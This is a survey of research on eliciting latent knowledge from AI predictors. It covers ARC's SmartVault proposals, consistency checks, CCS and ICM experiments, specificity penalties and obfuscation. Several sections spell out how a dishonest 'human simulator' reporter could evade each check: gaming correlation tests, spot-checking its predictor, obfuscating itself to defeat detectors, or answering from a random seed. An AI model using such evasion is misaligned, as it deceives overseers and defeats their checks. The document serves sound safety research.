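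Hubinger tries to repair the proposal by checking the condition on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. People would be wrong about many of those inputs, so the honest model should require agreement only on questions that people ought to understand. This exception creates a new problem, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". The second stage can fill in a model of a human who understands nothing, in which case the exception covers every question. The condition then always holds and saves no bits, so the complexity of the honest model's head again counts fully against it. Hubinger calls this "basically fatal" to the repaired version, although he thinks developers might be able to define a set of basic questions without referring to the human model.

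Other attacks distort the human model less. The human model might describe people who would never choose to live for a million years, so that it doesn't have to specify how anyone that old would answer. Christiano had proposed to block such changes by treating the honest head as fixed when training adjusts the model to make the heads agree. The version of this remedy that Hubinger could analyse only reduces the advantage of such attacks. He also notes that the scheme requires the description of people to be in the second stage, and that dividing the network there may take extra bits.

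### Why an ontology mismatch defeats the scheme

Even without these attacks, the savings depend on the honest head being mainly a description of language. If the AI models the world with different concepts than people do, the honest head also needs the map *c* from the AI's histories to human ones. Christiano soon concluded that the savings from his scheme probably could not offset the complexity this map adds.

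He compared two models. Both have to specify the world apart from people, and how language expresses the human picture of it. The honest model also specifies *c*, while the dishonest model specifies the human picture itself, including what people expect to happen and to see. Both then use agreement to fill in as much as possible. The dishonest model can also save bits by requiring the human picture to predict roughly the same footage as the AI's picture does. People may well have arrived at their picture by looking for a simple one that predicts what they see, so a simplicity prior with this requirement would need few bits to find it. There is no reason to expect a randomly chosen map *c* to lead to the human picture as often.

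In the Game of Life example, with patterns 1,000 cells wide, describing *c* takes 5 million bits and describing people's rules takes 10,100. Knowing *c* can save at most the 10,100 bits needed for those rules, so including it still adds nearly 5 million bits overall. Christiano was not fully confident in the general argument, and thought the map might be simple after all.

ARC later suggested another way to shorten the translator. If the predictor models the world as quarks, the reporter does not have to store the configuration of quarks that makes up a diamond. It could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and then search for a function of the quarks that fits those facts. This would help most when the predictor is simple and the translator is long, as in the Game of Life. But the developers would have to exclude the human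 simulator from the search, because its answers fit the same facts.

Other unwanted solutions may also fit. The earlier Game of Life write-up considers training a translation so that advancing the cells and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying people's rules. A translation that turns every scene into an empty board meets this condition perfectly, because an empty board stays empty.

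### Reusing the predictor's inference

A penalty on computation time at first seems open to the same objection as a penalty on complexity. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may depend on many of them. Even a trivial operation on each one then adds up to a lot of computation, while the human net stays the same size.

However, the amount of inference the simulator has to do in that net may not stay the same. To match an operator's labels, the simulator has to make the best inferences it can. In the earlier example of the hundred camera flaws, the predictor must already have worked out which flaw the operator used to predict the footage. The translator can read off the result, while the simulator has to search for the flaw again in human terms. If larger predictors do more of this work in advance, the translator's advantage could keep growing even as it needs more computation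 itself. Christiano and colleagues are much more hopeful about this approach than about the strategies they considered earlier.

The counterexample is a world in which the training questions need little inference. If a reporter could do exact inference in the human net, simulation would again take a fixed amount of computation, and translation would be slower than simulation for a large enough predictor. Exact inference is impossible in general. For example, a person who sees an encrypted message may have no practical way to recover the text. But the simulator only has to match the labels, and it may be able to do that without solving such hard problems.

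Adding encrypted messages to the training data would not help. The operator could write a note, encrypt it out of sight, hold the result up to the camera and then label the scene with the original text. The simulator can't decrypt the message. The predictor can't either, so its latent state doesn't contain the original text for the translator to report. Both reporters fail, so training on these examples doesn't favour either one.

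### What a penalty on time rewards

Developers can't penalise computation time alone, because a reporter could answer quickly by memorising the training answers in a table. They also have to penalise complexity, and the translator may do badly on that. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of arguments about such penalties, makes this objection to using them for ELK. Training would favour whichever reporter gained the most accuracy and speed for its complexity, and without careful tuning this could be the human simulator.

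The review also discusses whether a pressure for speed makes models take shortcuts that fail outside training. For example, a model of balls bouncing in a box can save time by checking only neighbouring balls for collisions, but it will go wrong once distant balls mix. Another worry is that the fastest reporter may itself search for a method of answering. The quickest way to search may be to try simple methods first, in which case penalizing computation time would favour simplicity.

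Even in a dataset that contains hard problems, a mixture of the two reporters can be faster than the translator. Suppose translation always takes 10¹³ operations, and human inference takes 10⁹ on an ordinary question and 10¹⁸ on a hard one. If one question in 10,000 is hard, the simulator averages about 10¹⁴ operations, so the translator is ten times faster. But a reporter that simulates people on ordinary questions and translates only on hard ones averages about 2 × 10⁹, so it is 5,000 times faster than the translator. It would still give the wrong answer when a photograph covers the lens, because a person finds that scene easy to interpret and the reporter would therefore simulate the person.

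A penalty on the average time a reporter takes per question favours the mixed reporter over the translator, but if developers penalise the longest time taken on any question, the two tie at 10¹³ operations. ARC would still regard the mixed reporter as progress, because training would have had to find the translation to build it.

For this approach to work, the dataset would need questions that the predictor answers while forecasting the video and that people can label with confidence. Inferring the answers in human terms would have to take a lot of computation, even for a reporter that sees the actions and the whole predicted video. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. ARC had no such dataset but could not rule one out, and left the question for further research. It thought that checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many different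 inputs might force a dishonest reporter to do extra work that single questions don't require.

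## Penalizing inconsistent answers

The human simulator answers each case separately, without making its answers consistent across cases. Each answer can look reasonable on its own while the answers together describe a world that is very unlikely to exist. ARC's next proposal is to run the predictor on many inputs, collect the reporter's answers, and penalise patterns that people find implausible.

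Suppose two scenes have almost the same actions and footage, and in both a photograph covers the camera lens, but in one a corner of the photograph has come loose. If a reporter finds tampering only in that scene, it is probably reporting what people can detect.

To compute the penalty, developers choose a quantity, such as the diamond's location, and list its possible values. They run the predictor many times, ask the reporter for the value each time and count how often it gives each answer. A person then rates how implausible those frequencies are. ARC would look for the quantities most likely to expose an inconsistency, because choosing them at random would be inefficient.

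A dishonest reporter has to do extra work because its answers must match those it gives on other inputs, and it doesn't know which inputs the developers will pick. ARC compares this to a result in complexity theory about questioning "provers", who may lie. A single prover with enough computing power can work out the most convincing story. Two provers who can't communicate have to tell matching stories without knowing what the other was asked. In general they can't do this even with exponential time, so honesty is their best strategy for a much wider range of questions.

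### Strange correlations

In ARC's worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. On the inputs considered, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to hide the theft. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Let *X* be an innocuous-looking property of the actions, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. Such accesses can corrupt neighbouring locations and be the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models this mechanism, so it assigns tampering a probability of 49% when *X* holds. People can notice *X*, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't see its significance and still assign tampering a probability of 1%. As a result, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, while people still assign 2%.

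The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred. It reports tampering in 49% of runs and a successful defence in 1%. The two events are independent, so both are reported in about 0.5% of runs.

The human simulator bases its answers on the footage, which shows a safe diamond in about half the runs. A person who sees the diamond in place thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera. The two explanations seem equally likely, and either one accounts for the footage, so there is no reason to assume both. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of all runs and a safe diamond in 25%, but hardly ever both in the same run.

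| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

(ARC puts the simulator's figure for both at 0.5%, but that is the share among runs where the diamond looks safe.)

The size of the effect follows from how badly people predict the footage. Let *L*<sub>H</sub> be the probability that people give to a safe-looking diamond when *X* holds, and *L*<sub>AI</sub> the predictor's probability. If people regard tampering and a successful defence as independent, and the diamond looks safe exactly when at least one of them happens, the simulator's answers satisfy

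$$\frac{\Pr(\text{both})}{\Pr(\text{tampering})\,\Pr(\text{safe})}=\frac{L_{\text{H}}}{L_{\text{AI}}}.$$

The ratio here is about 0.04. A ratio of 1 means no correlation, and it occurs only if people and the predictor agree about the footage. The simulator produces a negative correlation when people underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe, and a positive one when they overestimate it.

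Developers can therefore work out which sign of correlation to penalise. In each run they ask the reporter whether *X* holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. From the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers, they can tell whether people under- or overestimate, and they then penalise the correlation that a human simulator would produce. The direct translator's answers may also be correlated, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of the two actions. ARC argues that even then the simulator's correlation would be more negative.

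### A reporter that looks consistent

The breaker replies with a reporter that plays to the checks. ARC suspects that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth by themselves. Usually several consistent stories fit the evidence, and people choose between them on other grounds, such as a preference for simple explanations. Against the correlation test, the reporter could proceed as follows:

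1. It uses the human simulator to get initial probabilities for the variables in the human net.
2. It searches for properties *X*, *Y* and *Z* such that *X* holds in the current case and the simulator's answers would strongly correlate *Y* with *Z*.
3. It shifts the probabilities of *Y* and *Z* to cancel the correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage.
4. It repeats this until the saving on the consistency penalty outweighs the cost of departing from the answers people would give.

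In the example, the reporter could report tampering in 29% of runs, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.4%. The diamond still looks safe in half the runs and the two reports are no longer correlated, yet the reporter says the diamond is safe about 29 times as often as it is. Such a reporter could even look more consistent than the direct translator. Ideally the penalty would be lowest for honest answers, but that is hard to arrange when people's expectations contain systematic errors. ARC didn't know whether this ruled out the whole approach.

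The computation needed for most of the procedure depends only on the human net, and is negligible compared with that of a large enough predictor. Step 2 seems to be an exception. To predict the direction of the correlation, the reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a safe-looking diamond when *X* holds. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on several inputs where *X* holds. Cheating would then take a lot of computation, so a penalty on computation time could favour the direct translator.

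The breaker avoids this much computation by assuming that the reporter has a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup>*N*. Where the intermediate model disagrees with people, people are probably wrong, so the reporter can use the model to find which way they err. If computation per run is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model use 2,000*N* of computation, one five-hundred-millionth of what a single run of the predictor uses.

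ARC called its argument "very far from watertight". It had only sketched the cheating procedure, and a careful evaluation would have to specify the checks and the reporter precisely and confirm that the reporter gets a low loss. The argument also makes the substantial assumption that an intermediate model barely larger than the human net can still predict that *X* makes a safe-looking diamond much more likely. This may be impossible for an effect that only a vast predictor can learn. ARC thought it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

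The builder also needs a check that allows for human error without being so lenient that everything passes. ARC set this problem aside because it did not know how to turn even a simple check, one that an honest reporter would pass exactly, into a training algorithm. It was more hopeful about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent.

### Agreement among reporters

Some contestants in 2022 suggested comparing the answers of several reporters instead of one reporter's answers to several inputs. Developers would train the reporters on different data or from different random starting points, and select those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training prefers particular human simulators, they will tend to agree with one another, so selecting for agreement will favor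 them. ARC also thinks that getting even one direct translator into the group would achieve most of what a solution is meant to do.

For a developer who had to act at short notice, ARC instead recommends training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. The rule stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

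Canavan and colleagues tested a form of agreement using ensembles of 128 or 256 simple probes, built without labels. They added the probes one at a time, reversing a probe's answers if it agreed with the ensemble so far on half of the examples or fewer. They chose some probes at random and derived others by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the test on politicians' statements, ensembles of PCA probes were the only method whose answers matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning. These ensembles did not reliably overcome the difficulties in the other tests.

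### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early experiment used a much simpler kind of consistency, between a statement and its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without any labels. They take a yes–no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and once with "no" (*x*<sup>−</sup>). They record the model's activations for both and subtract the average for each kind of answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each version a probability *p* of being true, and training minimises

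$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 every time.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give. The method doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever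 choice gave the higher accuracy.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes–no property of the questions can satisfy this training objective. Let *h* be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others. A probe with *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *h* and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, although *h* is unrelated to truth. The theorem does not establish whether a simple probe could compute a given property or whether training would find it.

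In their experiments, training did find some unwanted properties. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned to predict that opinion instead. In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about new companies but did well on other topics.

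Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to face the same problem. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text, and those beliefs are consistent too. The human simulator, for example, reports the beliefs of an imagined observer. The experiments are only suggestive on this point because, as the researchers note, the probe in the film-review test may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. They also found that PCA, which ignores consistency, made similar predictions to CCS, so the consistency term may have contributed little.

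*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed repairing CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a conspicuous but distracting feature would have less effect. Canavan and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set *D* of examples *x*<sub>i</sub> with labels *y*<sub>i</sub>, the score is

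$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D),$$

where *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum, and *α* sets the balance. Without the second term, the search could do well by giving every example the same label.

The search usually starts from eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

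| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where each came from one human annotator. The last task is the closest to ELK because the human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's own labels elicited an ability that human labels would not have elicited. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

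ICM can only find a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Coherent labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same result on four other datasets, with a gain of about eight points on two opinion surveys. These results are only partly reassuring for ELK, because a human simulator's mistakes would also be coherent. A method that ranks coherence above accuracy could therefore select the simulator's labels over the true ones.

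*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours, so the most coherent answers are also those with the shortest description under the model. A builder who relies on coherence therefore has to show that the truth is simpler for the model than what people believe, the same difficulty that defeated the complexity penalty.

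Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much of ICM's success didn't depend on its elaborate search. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt alone recovered 53–93% of the improvement that many correctly labelled examples gave. A simple method that fed the model's answers back to it as examples, removing contradictions after each round, recovered 83–100%. When the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

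They also found a leak in the test on common misconceptions. The consistency rule forced all wrong answers to a question to share one label. For example, London and Rome were both among the wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. A model that confidently rejected Rome would be pushed to reject London too, even if it couldn't judge London separately. When the researchers ran the published ICM code on the task of choosing the better reply, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels would not know when to stop.

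### Consistency and accuracy

Canavan and colleagues then tested CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that needs less compute under less favourable conditions. In the maths test that added an irrelevant feature to one solution, more conspicuous features did more damage to accuracy. Adding a character who agreed with one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

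They also varied the mixture of training examples, because a developer looking for rare misbehaviour will mostly have examples of good behaviour. When 99% or all of the examples were safe sequences of computer commands, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at separating safe sequences from malicious ones. On maths, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct but, unexpectedly, as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Adding labels from easy questions to the CCS objective helped only sometimes.

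*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent in general, instead of fixing each kind of inconsistency separately. It is uncertain how much this would improve accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), models with more consistent conditional probabilities also made more accurate forecasts, partly because stronger models do better at both. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that such checks can expose mistakes even in models that outperform people, but that more consistent models did not necessarily perform better.

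*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found, by contrast, that among models with similar medical knowledge, those that applied a concept more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. This is only a correlation across models and doesn't show that consistency caused the mistakes, but a model that consistently applies a wrong idea will repeat the error wherever the idea comes up.

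## Detecting reporters that simulate humans

Consistency checks look for traces of human inference in a reporter's answers, but developers could also examine how the reporter produces those answers. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with almost any predictor. It contains a model of how people think, which another AI might be able to reuse. It also gives the same answers in any two worlds that look the same on camera. Researchers have tried to penalize reporters for each of these properties.

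### Working with many predictors

Christiano and colleagues propose a *specificity penalty*, which grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with. They compare the direct translator to a dictionary, since its answers depend on what a particular predictor's nodes stand for. For example, the translator might check whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th. If those nodes stood for something else, its answer would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the nodes that represent the video, so it would still give plausible answers if developers changed the rest of the predictor, and it would therefore receive a larger penalty.

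The idea is to offset part of a long translation's length with the bits it saves in describing the predictor. A reporter that works with few predictors reveals a lot about its own. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only eight predictors work with a given reporter. Given the reporter, three more bits are enough to identify the predictor. Christiano's two-head scheme similarly used agreement between heads to save bits in describing people.

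Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so the penalty measures how hard it is to find a simpler one. Starting from the real predictor *θ*, an optimizer searches for an alternative *θ′*. The alternative makes up a scene and its video, the reporter *r* answers questions about the scene, and people judge whether the answers look right given the video. If *C*(*θ′*, *r*) is the average loss they assign, and complexity is again the sum of squared parameters, then

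$$L(\theta')=C(\theta',r)+\lVert\theta'\rVert^2,\qquad \text{penalty}(r)=L(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta')+\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

If the search finds nothing better than the real predictor, the first two terms cancel and the penalty is only the reporter's complexity. If a much simpler predictor would have worked as well, the penalty also includes the difference in complexity between the two predictors.

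A reporter could cheat by making an alternative predictor hard to find, because a failed search looks the same as there being no alternative. Christiano and colleagues would therefore run the search alongside ordinary training and keep improving the same alternative predictor, which also saves computation. Another problem is a very simple predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen. Almost any reporter can give sensible answers about its scenes. To exclude it, people would have to check probabilities as well as individual answers, since it assigns burglaries far too low a probability.

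ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that memorises what its predictor should look like and spot-checks the predictor at random before each answer. If the predictor is the expected one, the simulator answers as a person would. Otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score for specificity, and the checks take very little computation.

Memorising the predictor takes parameters, so the counterexample depends on how complex the predictor is. For example, suppose the translator has size 60 and the plain simulator has size 20. Suppose also that with a predictor of size 1,000, the search can save 50 when it has to satisfy the translator and 100 when it has to satisfy the simulator.

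| Reporter | Penalty, predictor of size 1,000 | Penalty, predictor of size 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct translator | 60 + 50 = 110 | at least 60 |
| Human simulator | 20 + 100 = 120 | at most 25 |
| Human simulator that checks its predictor | 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 | 20 + 5 = 25 |

The translator has the lowest penalty when the predictor is large and the highest when it is small. With this formula, the breaker doesn't need the spot checks. The search can never save more than the predictor's whole size, so if the predictor is simple enough, even the plain simulator beats a long translator.

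A predictor can be simple to describe and still have an enormous number of nodes if the same few rules apply everywhere, as in the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a real predictor must also encode which starting conditions are likely, including which arrangements of atoms amount to people, and that this takes a lot of description, though the predictor might derive people from something simpler, such as the conditions from which they evolved. They doubted that this complication would make the penalty work but did not consider the question settled.

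### Filling in the reporter by consistency

When the predictor is simple, most of the complexity is in the translator, so ARC proposed using consistency to shorten the translator as well. In the earlier example of a predictor that models quarks, the reporter stores a few facts about diamonds instead of the arrangement of quarks that makes up a diamond.

Training would then have two levels. An outer search chooses the first part of the reporter, for instance a family of possible diamond detectors. An inner search fills in the rest by picking the detector that best fits what people believe about diamonds. The outer search scores the first part by how well the completed reporter answers the labelled questions. The reporter can run the inner search before it sees any scene, so it doesn't have to repeat a long computation for every question.

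The translator could be simpler than the simulator because a few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, while the simulator has to store everything people know about them. If the detector found from those few facts also matches other things people know about diamonds, that is evidence that it is the right one.

Nobody knows how to keep the inner search from selecting the simulator, which fits the same facts. The first part of the reporter would have to give a short specification of either a family of functions that excludes the simulator or a preference among functions that ranks it last. The rest of ELK research tries to design such a preference by hand. Here machine learning could look for one, which Christiano and colleagues think is worth trying if all else fails. They also point out that a suitable family may not exist.

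ARC was still more hopeful about specificity than about the other two properties. Christiano and colleagues thought predictors would typically be much more complex than reporters, and the penalty looks strong in that case. Filling in the reporter is aimed at the remaining case. They had no clear counterexample to using both together and thought this might be a plausible attack on the full problem. ARC had complete counterexamples to the contest proposals based on the other two properties, and gave the best of those proposals honourable mentions instead of prizes.

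### Containing a model of people

A human simulator has to do much of the same reasoning as a person, so developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour and see whether access to the reporter's activations helps it. The Alignment Research Center also suggests measuring how far developers have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well, or comparing its structure with that of a model known to predict people. An honest reporter and a human simulator both match people's answers to the labelled questions, so these tests have to involve predicting something else, such as what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they are.

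Calvin McCarter's contest entry, which received an honourable mention, calls for "mind-blindness" in the reporter. McCarter would train a human simulator to predict how people answer questions and explain their answers. A detector then tries to infer the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The reporter's training rewards correct answers and penalises any success by the detector. McCarter argued that a dishonest reporter could easily hide its ability to predict people, and might even have parameters that look innocent, but that it would be harder to run a simulation on real inputs without leaving signs in its activations.

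ARC's counterexample is an *obfuscated* human simulator, which gives the same answers as before but is so scrambled internally that its model of people is hard to pick out. Unscrambling it may be harder than training a new model of people from scratch, in which case access to its activations doesn't help the second model. McCarter's scheme could encourage obfuscation, because training against a detector rewards any scrambling that defeats it.

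Obfuscation also defeats an attempt to fix the specificity penalty. Two contestants proposed penalising reporters that developers could easily modify to work with many predictors. The simulator with spot checks seems to be such a reporter, since developers would only need to delete the checks. In an obfuscated version, the checks are too hard to find, so the reporter avoids the penalty.

### What cryptographers know about obfuscation

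Software companies have long scrambled their code to hide how their programs work, but other people regularly unscramble it. Cryptographers want a method that provably can't be undone. Ideally, the scrambled program would reveal nothing that a person couldn't learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that a 2001 result showed this ideal is impossible in general, because someone who has a program's code can do things an outsider can't, such as run the program on its own code.

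Researchers then aimed for *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Take two programs *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> of the same size that give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell which of them a scrambled program came from:

$$C_0(x)=C_1(x)\ \text{ for all } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad i\mathcal O(C_0)\approx_c i\mathcal O(C_1).$$

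*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) notes that making equivalent programs of the same size indistinguishable is easy with unlimited computation. An obfuscator can list all programs of that size that do the same thing and output the first in alphabetical order, which is the same for every program on the list.

Efficient obfuscation was much harder to achieve. For years, every construction relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that efficient obfuscation exists if four long-studied computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

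The Alignment Research Center wrote that such obfuscation would make it impossible to use the reporter for essentially anything except getting its answers. The definition guarantees only that an obfuscated simulator is no easier to adapt than any other program of the same size that gives the same answers. The counterexample therefore works only if at least one such program is hard to adapt. A breaker may assume this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

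A more practical objection is that obfuscation takes too much computation. Buterin calls the running time of the best-founded schemes "literally galactic" and puts it above *λ*<sup>10</sup>, where *λ* measures the level of security and is usually 100 or 120. If that is the factor by which obfuscation slows a program down, a simulator that needed 10⁹ operations would need more than 10²⁹ once obfuscated, and a translator that takes 10¹³ would be far faster. A reader of the contest results raised this objection in 2022, citing a test in which obfuscating a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of code. ARC replied that the slowdown is a constant factor for a given level of security, while the gap between simulation and translation can be as large as the breaker likes. The worst-case game allows this, but in this example it requires a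 predictor so large that translating from it takes more than 10²⁹ operations.

Faster methods have weaker guarantees. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes "diamond iO", which relies on less-tested assumptions and is still too slow to use. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes "local mixing", which adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles the gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups of them with others that do the same job. No proof reduces its security to a well-studied mathematical problem. Its designers hope that repeated attacks and repairs will make it trustworthy, as happened with hash functions. A bad reporter may not need obfuscation this strong, because it only has to defeat the particular test the developers use. ARC thinks simpler scrambling would defeat each of the tests that contestants proposed.

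The same reader doubted that obfuscation would work in practice, because a network's activations must be in a form the rest of the network can use, and another network should be able to learn to use them too. ARC agreed that gradient descent could probably learn to read an obfuscated reporter. But a penalty must also not apply to the direct translator, and developers could turn the translator into a predictor of people too if they made enough changes. The tests can distinguish the two reporters only if unscrambling the simulator is simpler than making those changes.

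### Ignoring hidden facts

When a hacked camera hides a theft, the human simulator gives the same answers as when the diamond is safe, but the direct translator does not. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The reward could depend on how hard the answers are to predict, or on how much they change when the predictor's latent state changes.

Current systems show why developers might want such a reward. *Activation verbalization* methods use one language model to describe another's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the descriptions seem to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the other model's input text alone. Good scores on those tasks therefore don't show that the method uses the activations, just as good answers on labelled scenes don't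 show that a reporter uses the latent state.

But a reporter can depend on the latent state without reporting what it represents. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter treats the latent state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random choice. It works out which stories a person would consider possible after watching the video and how likely each one is. It then uses the seed to pick one of these stories and answers every question from it. Its answers fit the video and one another, and they change whenever the seed does, but they are unconnected to what happened to the diamond.

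The random-seed reporter's answers can vary more than an honest reporter's. In the earlier example of strange correlations, tampering has occurred in about 99% of runs where *X* holds and the diamond looks safe, though people would put the chance at about 50%. When asked whether there was tampering in these runs, the direct translator almost always answers yes, so its answers carry only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per run. The random-seed reporter answers yes half the time, which gives one bit, the maximum for a yes–no answer. Rewarding unpredictability would therefore select the random-seed reporter.

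Picking a story this way takes only a little more complexity and computation than simulating a human. So wherever the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the random-seed reporter is too, and penalizing complexity or computation time doesn't help. Its stories still follow human expectations, so over many runs they would show the same suspicious correlations as the plain simulator's answers, unless the reporter also adjusted them to pass the consistency check. Other contestants tried to reward only variation that carries useful information, by testing whether a second AI could use the answers.

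## Tying the reporter to causes inside the predictor

The random-seed reporter can take its arbitrary number from almost any part of the latent state. The direct translator reads variables that the predictor computes on its way to the predicted video. The human simulator needs the video itself, which comes last because the predictor needs no further computation once it has produced one. Several strategies use these differences by restricting which of the predictor's values a reporter can use, or by changing those values and seeing what happens to the reporter's answers.

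### Penalising late variables

Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's values to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that went into producing them. They compare this to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the outputs on earlier layers. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips later in the video. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rest of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will see the rip.

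The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, as an ordinary speed penalty does. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and compute everything else itself. A more detailed version of the proposal combines the two penalties into one on the reporter's average computing time. When the predictor samples one course of events, it uses random numbers to decide whatever is uncertain. The reporter receives these random numbers, the actions and the first part of the video instead of the finished latent state. It can recompute any of the predictor's variables from them, but a late variable takes longer because the reporter first has to compute the variables that lead to it. The penalty therefore discourages both the use of late variables and long reasoning.

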